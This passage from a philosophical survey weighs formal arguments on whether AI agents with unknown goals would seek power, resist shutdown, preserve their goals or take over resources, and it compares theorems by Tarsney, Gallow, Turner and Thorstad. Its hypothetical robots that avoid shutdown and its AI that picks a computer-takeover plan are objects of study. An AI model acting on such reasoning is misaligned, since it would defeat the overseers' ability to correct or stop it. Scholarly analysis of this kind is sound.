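Turner and colleagues caution that their results cover optimal agents in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a count of rearranged reward functions gives little information about how an actual agent will behave. An author's note added to the blog post in 2023 calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it misrepresents what rewards do in training.

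### Resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a model with no random draws. It divides the universe into separate regions, and they ask what an agent would do in a region whose state doesn't matter to it. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. All the sets are finite, and the agent always finds the best strategy.

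A "cheap lunch" in this model is a plan for one region that brings in new resources and eventually replaces any it uses to get started, as solar panels take energy to make but later generate more. A "free lunch" needs no starting resources. Suppose an agent doesn't care about a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal strategies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that some optimal strategy then gathers resources in that region, since the agent loses nothing by doing so. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, *every* optimal strategy gathers resources there. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as what it gains elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

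Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it, to get one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s to flip, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

These theorems prove certainties rather than the tendencies that Turner and colleagues prove, but they assume more about the agent. A forecaster still needs to know how likely the agent is to be indifferent or nearly indifferent to the region, and the model provides no way to estimate that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also place the agent outside the model's universe, so they can represent its survival only crudely.

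### Random agents and reachable lotteries

Tarsney aims for results that depend less on the environment or on how utility accumulates over time. He describes a situation as a decision tree with a finite number of branches, where the agent chooses the path at some forks and chance determines it at others. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its forks, possibly by randomizing, and so determines a lottery over final outcomes. The agent's reachable set at a given point is the set of lotteries it can bring about from there. To choose between two branches, the agent only needs to compare the best lottery in each branch's reachable set.

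A triangle can represent every lottery over three outcomes. At each corner one outcome is certain, and points nearer to a corner make that outcome more probable. A reachable set is a patch of the triangle with no dents or holes, because an agent that can bring about two lotteries can also randomize between them and so reach any point on the line that joins them. A utility function corresponds to a direction in which expected utility rises steadily, and the agent picks a point in its patch that lies as far in that direction as possible.

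Tarsney makes three assumptions about the random draw:

- It is *symmetric*, so it satisfies the symmetry assumption.
- It is *regular*, so every range of utility functions, however narrow, has some chance of containing the agent's.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such a system would have no goals to speak of.

He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or follow any particular distribution. If two options are equally good, the random agent picks one by chance.

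He then distinguishes three grades of convergence for a choice between two options, one of which ranks higher in power. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition has to hold for every distribution that meets the three assumptions, so a forecaster who accepts the assumptions needn't choose among these distributions.

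### Four ways of having more power

For Tarsney, having more power means being able to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves a proposition about each.

| Relation | The reachable set in the more powerful position contains | Highest grade proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | the other set, plus something more | Strict |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | the other set, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
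| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | a relabeled copy of the other set, plus something more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | a relabeled copy of the other set, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

Inclusion is the simplest. An agent can't be worse off in a position where it can do everything it could do in the other, and more. To show that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set, Tarsney picks a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the smaller set is convex, a straight line can separate it from that lottery. An agent whose utility increases across the line toward the lottery prefers the larger set, and so does any agent with nearly the same utilities. Regularity gives these agents a probability above zero. All other agents either prefer the larger set or are indifferent and choose at random, so the probability of choosing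 the larger set exceeds 1/2.

The probability may not exceed one half by much. Suppose one branch offers a free choice among nine outcomes, and the other offers the same nine and a tenth. If no two outcomes are tied, the tenth is the agent's favorite with probability 1/10, and the agent then takes the larger menu. Otherwise the menus are equally good and it takes the larger one half the time, so the total probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the larger menu also carries a tiny risk of something worse than the agent's favorite, the nine agents in ten whose favorite is on both menus will turn it down, and the probability drops from 55% to about 10%. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the larger menu no longer offers everything the smaller one does. But most of the original 55% came from agents who were indifferent between the menus and chose at random.

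Interiority rules out such ties. Suppose an agent in the weaker position faces a 50% chance of outcome *x*, 30% of *y* and 20% of *z*. In the stronger position, it can also move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all three equally, it can do slightly better by moving a point from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. A random agent has probability zero of valuing all three equally, so it chooses the stronger position with probability 1.

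Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost. Tarsney grants that his first two proofs are elementary, but replies that the results also show when agents will take risks for power. Suppose the agent in the example assigns utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to *x*, *y* and *z*. The weaker position is then worth 0.65 to it and the stronger one 0.66, so it would accept a risk of up to about 1.5% of ending up with *z* to move to the stronger position. Proposition 2 guarantees that every agent with goals will accept some risk for such a move, but that risk may be small.

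Inclusion and interiority compare only positions in which the agent can affect the same outcomes. The robot's doors lead to different outcomes, as do most real options. Tarsney's other two relations allow for this by relabeling the outcomes. If swapping the names of some outcomes turns one reachable set into another, the two sets confer equal power, and by symmetry an agent with randomly drawn goals is equally likely to prefer either. Adding lotteries to one set can't make it less attractive, so permuted inclusion is weakly convergent.

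Choosing the branch with more lotteries isn't strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries may be useful only to agents who would have chosen that branch anyway. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An agent that goes down can choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down.

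Permuted interiority breaks this tie. Suppose one branch offers a single lottery with an 80% chance of *x* and 10% each of *y* and *z*. The other offers an 80% chance of *y* and 10% each of *x* and *z*, and also lets the agent move one percentage point between any two outcomes. Agents that clearly prefer *x* to *y* still take the first branch, so the convergence isn't absolute. But some agents prefer *x* to *y* so slightly that they switch to the second branch for the adjustable point, and no agents switch the other way. With independent, uniform utilities, this raises the probability of the second branch from 50% to about 50.5%.

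Tarsney's guarantees are minimums, and the true probability may be much higher. Only permuted inclusion applies to the robot's choice, because shutdown is a relabeled copy of painting. Proposition 3 therefore guarantees only that the room is at least as likely as shutdown, though counting the swaps gives the room a probability of 3/4.

### Survival, information and resources

These relations cover several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists. For survival, the prediction depends heavily on how the forecaster describes death. In the corridor, shutdown is an outcome that the robot might like best, and entering the room means giving it up. If the room also contains an off switch, the robot can enter and still choose shutdown later. The room then offers every outcome available through the other door, and the probability that the robot enters it rises from 3/4 to 7/8.

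Tarsney gets a stronger result by treating death as the end of the agent's influence. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, namely whatever the world does without it. He argues that, "with a modicum of idealization", a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and that it could usually also shift the probabilities in any direction. Survival then ranks above death by interiority, and an agent with randomly drawn goals chooses it with probability 1. The idealization can fail when others respond differently to an idle agent than to a destroyed one, as when engineers would spend years trying to capture an idle robot but would go home once it was destroyed.

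The inclusion argument also applies to information. An agent that learns something for free can always ignore it and act as it would have done, so learning never shrinks its reachable set. This is closely related to Good's theorem, that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer. Ann and Ben disagreed earlier about carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain was 60%. If both are offered a free and perfect weather forecast, Ann will take the umbrella only if it is going to rain, which raises her expected utility from 5 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Ben will do the same, which raises his from 4.4 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. Someone who couldn't predict whether either of them would take an umbrella could still predict that both would check the forecast. A walker who hated umbrellas enough to leave hers at home in any weather would neither gain nor lose by checking.

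Interiority covers all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power, if they make an agent better at achieving whatever it wants. Tarsney calls this link more tenuous, because few resources help with every goal. He also expects that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options ranked by inclusion or interiority, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Earning money and checking the weather both take time, for example. He defends the results as useful approximations, noting that people still learn from Good's theorem even though information is almost never free.

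### How much likelier

These theorems mostly let an observer predict which of two options is more likely. Apart from Proposition 2, Tarsney makes no claim about how much more likely, and his Proposition 5 shows that no ranking by power can settle every pair of options. More exact forecasts need a specific distribution of utilities or an environment simple enough that the observer can count the outcomes. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a position in tic-tac-toe where one move keeps five final outcomes open and each of the other five moves ends the game. With uniform random rewards, a patient player chooses the move that keeps the game going with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 10%. Predicting that move is therefore right only half the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess among the six moves.

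Tarsney thinks the exact numbers may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Adding these risks to the corridor example shows why this likelihood is hard to calculate. Suppose the robot can submit to shutdown or try to break into the room, and the attempt works half the time. All utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

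| If the attempt fails, the robot ends up in | Probability that it tries |
|---|---|
| The same shutdown | 75% |
| A fifth state, with a utility drawn like the others | 62.5% |
| A state that is certain to have a utility of 0 | 37.5% |

In the top row the robot has nothing to lose by trying, so it tries whenever it likes something in the room better than shutdown. In the other rows, the chance that shutdown is worse than the attempt equals the attempt's average value, because shutdown's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. This is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 when failure leads to a fifth random state, and 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375 when it leads to a worthless one. The robot is more likely to submit than to try only in the bottom row, which is also the only row where the forecaster has used a fact about what the robot wants. Under the symmetry assumption she can't say that failure would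 be bad for the robot, because the state it leads to is as likely to be the robot's favorite as its least favorite.

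## The case that unknown goals support only weak predictions

Some philosophers accept that an agent's goals may be effectively random but doubt that much follows about its behavior. Dmitri Gallow develops this doubt in the most detail, using an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He sets aside his own worries that a capable system might have no desires at all and that training it for a task might make it want to do that task. He grants that Sia's desires are drawn at random, and asks whether any of the *n* acts available to her has more than a 1/*n* chance of being chosen.

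### One-off decisions

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and Sia's desires assign each world a number for how well it satisfies her. The forecaster treats these numbers as random draws that meet three conditions. Every world's number has the same expected value. Each number is as likely to exceed that value by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. The numbers are also independent, so learning some of them would not help the forecaster predict the others.

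Gallow also prefers "grand" worlds, which include the act Sia performed, so two acts can never lead to the same world. Gallow wants the model to allow for a Sia who wants to calculate digits of π and dislikes taking a break to seize resources.

He begins with Proposition 1, which states that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor one and infinitely many favor the other. Believers in instrumental convergence can accept this, since they claim only that *most* goals favor certain means. Proposition 3 counts against that claim. It states that random desires are exactly as likely to make act A better than act B as to make B better than A, whatever the two acts are. This is because any set of desires Sia might have can be flipped around the average, so that a world she valued three points above it is now valued three points below. The flipped desires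 are just as probable and reverse all her preferences.

Suppose Sia can either stay safe or play one round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. By Proposition 3, she plays with probability 50%, because she might prefer the world in which she gambles and lives, or the one in which she dies, to staying safe. It also follows that in a one-off decision, she is never more than 50% likely to choose any particular act. She chooses an act only if she prefers it to every alternative, and the probability that she prefers it to any given alternative is only 50%.

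With three or more acts, Sia can still be more likely to choose some than others. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average of many independent numbers tends to fall near the middle. An act whose outcome is certain is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow measures how certain an act's outcome is by squaring the probabilities of its possible worlds, adding them and taking the square root. The result is 1 for an act with one certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.5 for an even chance of four. If the desires follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses these three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, which match the figures in Gallow's illustration.

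So this bias toward leaving less to chance raises the forecaster's probability from 33% to 38%. He also proves that, in a choice among three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

The favored act may also not be on Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Sia seems to leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter. And if she is very disruptive, her death might make the future more predictable.

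### Decisions with several steps

Much of the case for instrumental convergence is about what an agent does early so that it can do more later, and Gallow finds a larger effect in such cases. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to like any of them best, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This is a bias toward choices that allow more choices later, and the same bias gives the robot in the corridor a 3/4 probability of entering the room.

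Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias toward survival. He returns to Russian roulette, but now the safe option ends the game, while a player who survives a round gets the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, ranging from stopping at once to playing all ten. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, as Gallow supposes, she starts by pulling the trigger with probability 10/11. She would have about a 16% chance of surviving all ten rounds. She is more likely to pull the trigger because doing so might give her more choices, even though it might also kill her.

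This example works because the risky option is the one that leads to further choices. In the situations that worry people, such as an engineer reaching for the plug, the option that risks death usually also leaves fewer later choices, so the same bias favors survival. This is consistent with Gallow's conclusion that whether the bias favors survival depends on the decision. He knows of a natural way to spread probabilities over desires, but not over the decisions a superintelligence might face.

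People have suggested to Gallow in conversation that acquiring resources and technology would have far fewer downsides for a superintelligence such as Sia than for humans, so she would be more willing to pursue them. He replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming there are few of them means assuming something about her desires. This seems only half right. Whether Sia minds dismantling an asteroid depends on her desires, but how long it takes her and how often she fails depend on her abilities, and most goals are better served by working quickly and failing less often.

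An agent with several goals is even harder to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set, so a forecaster can't conclude anything about the agent without knowing its goals and how much weight each has. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to "promote" a goal and argues that Bostrom's argument needs an answer to that question.

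The best objection to Gallow came from a reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, the draft he posted online. The reader argued that more control over the future is valuable for nearly all random goals, so most agents would improve their technology early and use it later. Gallow answered that more plans may begin with a step that opens up options, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he did not know which of these opposing biases would be stronger. He was confident only that, for any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one.

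The reader accepted this last point but replied that it is the wrong comparison and that nearly all the plans that turn out best could still begin with "improve technology". The reader also proposed a case without either bias, in which better technology leaves the number of available actions unchanged but makes each action ten times as powerful. In a small version of this case, Sia can improve her technology or skip that step, and then she makes one of three changes to the world. Without the better technology, the changes are tiny and lead to three nearly identical worlds. With it, they lead to three very different ones. Under Gallow's conditions, the six worlds are equally likely to be her favorite, so she improves her technology with probability 1/2. But if she values the three nearly identical worlds exactly alike, there are in effect four worlds, three of which require the better technology,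 and the probability is 3/4.

Much therefore depends on Gallow's condition that how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes the others. Another reader of the draft objected to this condition because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. That seems right for any goal one can describe in a sentence. For example, an agent that wants paperclips won't love a world with a million of them and hate a world with a million and one. Gallow responds to such complaints by asking which distribution the critics would prefer. He chose the most natural one he could think of, and meant it as the charitable reading of a thesis about agents whose desires could be anything.

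### Why Tarsney's results are more favorable

Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose some kinds of power with certainty, while in a one-off decision, Sia never chooses any act with a probability above one half. Both are ordinary expected-utility maximizers. Most of the difference arises because Tarsney's agent has utilities only for final outcomes, so it values an outcome equally however it got there, while Sia can also care about how it reaches an outcome.

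In the earlier example of a lottery over three outcomes, the stronger position adds one movable percentage point of probability, and Tarsney's agent is certain to choose that position. If we instead count each outcome twice, once for each position it can come from, and draw all six utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent chooses the stronger position falls to just under 51%. This is because the movable point is worth only 0.005 on average, while the separate draws typically make one position better than the other by about 0.2.

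The same thing happens in the corridor. When the room has its own off switch, Tarsney's robot enters it with probability 7/8. But if shutdown inside the room and shutdown behind the other door count as different worlds, there are five worlds, four of which the robot reaches through the room, and the probability falls to 4/5.

Tarsney comes close to this point when he considers agents with preferences about their own actions. Such an agent might be averse to seeking power, and the aversion could be arbitrarily strong, so no forecast about these agents could be certain. But a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction. Tarsney suggests that these agents might still, on balance, be more likely to choose the more powerful position. The 51% figure is consistent with his suggestion, but it supports only a weak prediction.

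Both models depend on an assumption about the agent's goals. Tarsney's gives no weight to how the agent reaches an outcome, and Gallow's gives this as much weight as everything else. Most people would rather earn a fortune than inherit it, but they care far more about whether they get one. If AI agents are like that, the right probability lies between those the two models give, and the forecaster needs to know roughly how much the agent cares about its methods. A machine that wants only paperclips would be close to Tarsney's agent.

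### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow partly confirms. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires so that her later self would pick *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, the change can't help her, and it hurts her if she prefers *b*. Assuming she tosses a coin when she is indifferent, she keeps her desires with probability 3/4. If she may also care about whether her desires change, she compares the world in which she changes them and gets *a* with the better of the two worlds in which she keeps them and gets *a* or *b*. When all three worlds are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

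Gallow expects this to carry over to many other decisions, but not all. In one counterexample, Sia wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, so she can't serve her goal without changing it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against even this bias. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The thesis of instrumental convergence is only about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting "suitable means" to one's ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never violates this requirement by dropping a goal, because it never has the goal while failing to take a means the goal requires.

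Suppose, for example, that Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Her behavior doesn't conflict with the goal while she has it, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

The obvious objection is that Ronya acted irrationally on Monday, when she still had the goal and did something that would defeat it. A critic in the paper's discussion on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, makes this objection with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated such cases, and hold that rationality about means doesn't forbid setting yourself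 up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic answers that the timing of the failure doesn't matter. Marian is irrational if she declines to take a necessary means to something she wants now, and keeping the goal is a necessary means.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument, at least for goals about the future. If Marian wants a blue wall, she wants it to be blue on Wednesday, whatever she thinks of the color by then.

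Other participants made the point in terms of utility. An agent that judges each future by its current values protects its goals, while an agent that judges each future by the values it will have then has a reason to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, if it can. The formal work on instrumental convergence assumes the first kind of agent. Southan replies that the argument assumes neither kind, because an agent that abandons its goal avoids losing satisfaction but need not gain any.

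Southan also concedes two points in the discussion that matter more to a forecaster than the argument itself. First, keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational, even if dropping it isn't irrational. Second, the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. Someone who accepted all of it could still bet that Marian will press the button, as long as they didn't claim that she must.

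### Dreamland

Thorstad challenges the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which count the ways of rearranging rewards that favor each option. He modifies a model in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything the rooms offer, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

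Suppose nine such states replace shutdown behind the robot's other door, while the room still leads to painting, gardening or chess. The robot's favorite is now one of the nine with probability 9/12, so it enters Dreamland three times out of four. It chose that door only one time in four when the door led to a single shutdown state.

Thorstad thinks defenders can respond in two ways, both bad. They can accept the result, but then engineers could make most AI agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, and the danger wouldn't last long. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds this plausible, but defenders would then have to abandon the method, because if nine similar states should count as one, they can't conclude much from the modeler drawing shutdown as a single state.

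Defenders can do better on the second option than Thorstad allows. If the robot values the nine states alike, the probability of the room returns to 3/4. But the forecaster needs a reason to think that the robot values painting, gardening and chess differently. If it values those three alike as well, the probability returns to 1/2.

Another reply, which seems stronger, is that the robot is more likely to choose Dreamland only if it can't have the same pleasures elsewhere, and a free robot with a computer can also count sheep. Suppose the room offers the nine harmless states too. Then the robot loses nothing by entering it. One time in four, its favorite state is available only in the room. Otherwise it chooses between the room and Dreamland at random, with equal chances, so it enters the room with probability 5/8. This result comes from Tarsney's relation of inclusion rather than from a count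 of states, and enlarging Dreamland can lower the probability toward one half but never below it. The result holds only if the free robot can do everything it could have done in Dreamland, including being left in peace, and if it doesn't care which door it used.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Dreamland is a new case of an old problem in probability theory. According to the principle of indifference, if you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, you should treat them as equally likely. But the resulting probabilities depend on how you list the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter, and you know nothing else about them. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a meter is 1/2. But such a cube has a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic meter, and if all volumes are equally likely, the chance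 is 1/8.

The symmetry assumption applies this principle to a list of outcomes. Here are four lists for the original corridor, which has one door to shutdown and one to the room. For each list, the robot is equally likely to prefer any item.

| Final states on the list | Probability that the robot enters the room |
|---|---|
| Shut down; running | 50% |
| Shut down by day; shut down by night; painting; gardening; chess | 60% |
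| Shut down; painting; gardening; chess | 75% |
| Shut down; watercolors; oils; gardening; chess | 80% |

The robot and the corridor are the same in every row, and only the descriptions change. Tarsney's results don't protect against this. They hold for every distribution that meets his assumptions, but those assumptions apply to a list of outcomes that someone has already drawn up.

Some of Gallow's results also depend on how finely worlds are divided. An act that is certain to lead to one world scores 1 on his measure of how little an act leaves to chance. If that world is split into a hundred equally likely versions, each with its own independent value, the score drops to 0.1. The 38% in his illustration would also change. Proposition 3 is unaffected, because its 50% holds for any list that meets his conditions.

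Some of the convergence results also survive. Tarsney's proofs for inclusion and interiority don't use symmetry. They assume only that no range of utility functions is impossible and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. A forecaster who relies on them doesn't have to worry about how many states there are. But these results are the most exposed to Gallow's objection, because if the agent cares about the route, its options hardly ever include one another.

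A defender might hope to find a list that is better than the rest. One reader of Gallow's draft thinks the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces, but relying on it would mean giving up on prediction from ignorance. A more modest defender could try several reasonable lists and trust only the forecasts that hold on all of them. In the table, the robot's probability of entering the room is never below one half, so "at least even odds" is a safer forecast than "three in four" because it is a weaker claim. Even that forecast depends on which lists seem reasonable, since someone who distinguished a dozen ways of being shut down would get a probability well below one half.

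### Reshuffled values

Thorstad's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2, so it will shut itself down. If the same values were rearranged among the states, the 3 may go to a state in one of the rooms, and the agent would then enter that room. But the agent acts on the values it has, so Thorstad argues that we can learn little or nothing about what it will do from what it would have done with rearranged values.

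He uses his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways of arranging the four numbers. That fraction grows with each crime he thinks of, but he doesn't become any more likely to commit one.

In an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad distinguishes two ways to read a claim about what "most" reward functions favor. If the claim is about a particular agent, it adds nothing, because the agent's calculations already include any uncertainty it has about its rewards. So the claim must be that the designers or the environment could easily have been different enough to give the agent rearranged values. That depends on how agents come to have their values, which the theorems do not cover.

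On a third reading, the count describes the forecaster's ignorance. Someone who bets on a shuffled deck gives the top card a 1/4 chance of being a heart because she doesn't know its suit. She needn't believe that the card could easily have had a different one. In the same way, an observer who knew only that Thorstad assigned four numbers to four acts might reasonably give helping the old lady a 1/4 chance.

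We'd never say that about Thorstad, because we know he is a human being who grew up among other people. His example is persuasive largely because readers know this and the count leaves it out. The more we know about how an AI agent got its values, the stronger the objection is. Thorstad believes we know a fair amount, since people choose the training, though imperfectly, and a superintelligent agent should be able to learn some morality from it. If he is right, forecasters don't need the count. If we can learn very little from the training, they are back to the deck of cards and the problem of how to divide it.

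### When a modest probability is enough

The usual answer to all these objections is that even weak forecasts can justify precautions. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the burden of taking precautions against an agent, the precautions are worth taking whenever they would remove a risk of more than 1 in 10,000. Small risks also add up. If each of twenty agents has an independent 5% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one will try is 64%.

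Gallow could accept this arithmetic. He argues against Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the *default* outcome of creating a superintelligence, and he warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". He says that if he were asked for a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but not at all likely to pick either.

His own results even imply a minimum risk. In a one-off decision among *n* acts, Proposition 5 gives every act a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. For ten acts that is about 0.2%, or twenty times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. If wiping out humanity is one of ten things Sia can do, this is enough to justify the precautions.

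But the same minimum applies to dancing the Macarena, since it comes from the forecaster's ignorance and Sia's abilities. A forecaster who had never heard of instrumental convergence would worry more, because her blind guess would be 10%. To add anything, the theory has to change that guess by enough to change a decision. It may sometimes do so, since the difference between 50% and 75% would matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent control of its own off switch. But at stakes of ten thousand to one, she would take the precautions at either probability, so the theory would not affect her decision.

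## The case that prediction must start from how an AI was trained

Thorstad objected that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of how it would act if those values were reshuffled, and that people know something about where an AI's values come from. Alex Turner, who proved the best-known theorems about random reward functions, now holds a broader version of this view. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that predicting dangerous behavior from an AI requires taking a stance on how that AI selects its plans. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how the system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and way of searching for options.

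Turner is responding to Zack M. Davis, who said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, and not about AI psychology. If Davis were right, a forecaster could ignore how an AI was trained.

### What the world decides and what the agent decides

Turner agrees that reality determines a lot about which plans can work. He imagines standing in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. He has only a few minutes, so no plan will get him both kinds of fruit, whatever he wants and however he thinks. But the hallway doesn't determine whether he goes for the apples or the bananas, or stays where he is.

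Turner represents an AI's choice of plan as a function that takes the set of possible plans and returns the one the AI will carry out. One such function returns the plan most likely to succeed. Another discards the dangerous plans first and returns the best remaining one. Suppose an AI has to design a better battery. Its most reliable plan works 90% of the time but involves taking over other people's computers, and its best harmless plan works 80% of the time. The first function returns the takeover plan, and the second returns the harmless one, which is ten percentage points less likely to work. Turner calls this difference the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but the AI's own way of choosing plans determines whether it accepts the lower chance of success.

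If a task has no safe plan, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, attempting it is dangerous almost regardless of the AI's psychology. Any danger comes from the AI when safe plans are easy to find. Most tasks people care about presumably fall in between. Omohundro's chess robot would never accept a less effective plan because it was safer, since nothing in its utility function counts against robbing banks, so Davis's remark is nearly true of that robot. The remark is less obviously true of an AI trained to care about how it gets things done.

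### Most goals and most plans

Turner thinks Davis's remark also conflates two claims. One is instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals. The other, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that would achieve some very hard goal are dangerous. Rob Bensinger defended the second claim in 2023. He imagined drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve something like running a copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer. He expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

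If so, a forecaster would need to know only that the AI will succeed, not what it wants. Turner replies that AIs don't pick plans at random, and that weighting plans by length already assumes something about how an AI picks them. An AI averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people.

A made-up example shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose 1,000 plans would work and 990 of them are dangerous. An AI that picks one at random picks a dangerous plan 99% of the time. Now suppose it recognizes and rejects 95% of the dangerous plans, then picks at random from what remains. About 50 dangerous plans survive alongside the 10 safe ones, so it still picks a dangerous plan 83% of the time. It would have to recognize 99.9% of the dangerous plans to bring that down to 9%.

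So if dangerous plans are common enough, a fairly good aversion to danger may not help much. Turner allows for a similar conjecture, that optimizing hard for success might by default produce AIs that select dangerous plans, in large part because so many of the plans are unsafe. But the calculation assumes that the AI considers plans in no particular order. An AI that started with the methods human scientists already use might reach one of the ten safe plans first, and whether it starts with those methods depends on its psychology.

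### The gas comparison

A commenter under Turner's post objects that something can matter in principle without mattering much in practice. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on the left. The obvious explanation is that hardly any arrangement of the particles is so lopsided. This explanation holds even though the person could in principle have installed a device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. Similarly, the commenter suggests, "most programs that produce a mind-uploading device also kill humanity" might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI killed humanity, even though its makers could in principle have built a different one.

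Such counts quickly become overwhelming as the number of particles grows. With 100 particles, more than 55 will be on the left about 14% of the time. With 10,000 particles, the chance that more than 5,500 will be there is less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>, and any ordinary container holds vastly more than 10,000 particles.

Turner answers that the danger would still come from how people draw from the space of programs, not from the space itself, and that the AI's psychology matters more for some tasks than for others. The commenter concedes that AI may not resemble the gas, and claims only that nobody in the discussion had given a good argument either way.

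There is at least one reason to doubt the resemblance. Counting works for the gas because the movement of the hand on the door doesn't depend on where the particles are. Developers, by contrast, look at what an AI does and adjust it in response, so training is more like the tracking device. It is a poor tracking device, since developers can correct only the behavior they see. How poor it is, and whether it is good enough, are empirical questions that we can't answer by counting programs.

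### Why Turner distrusts his own theorems

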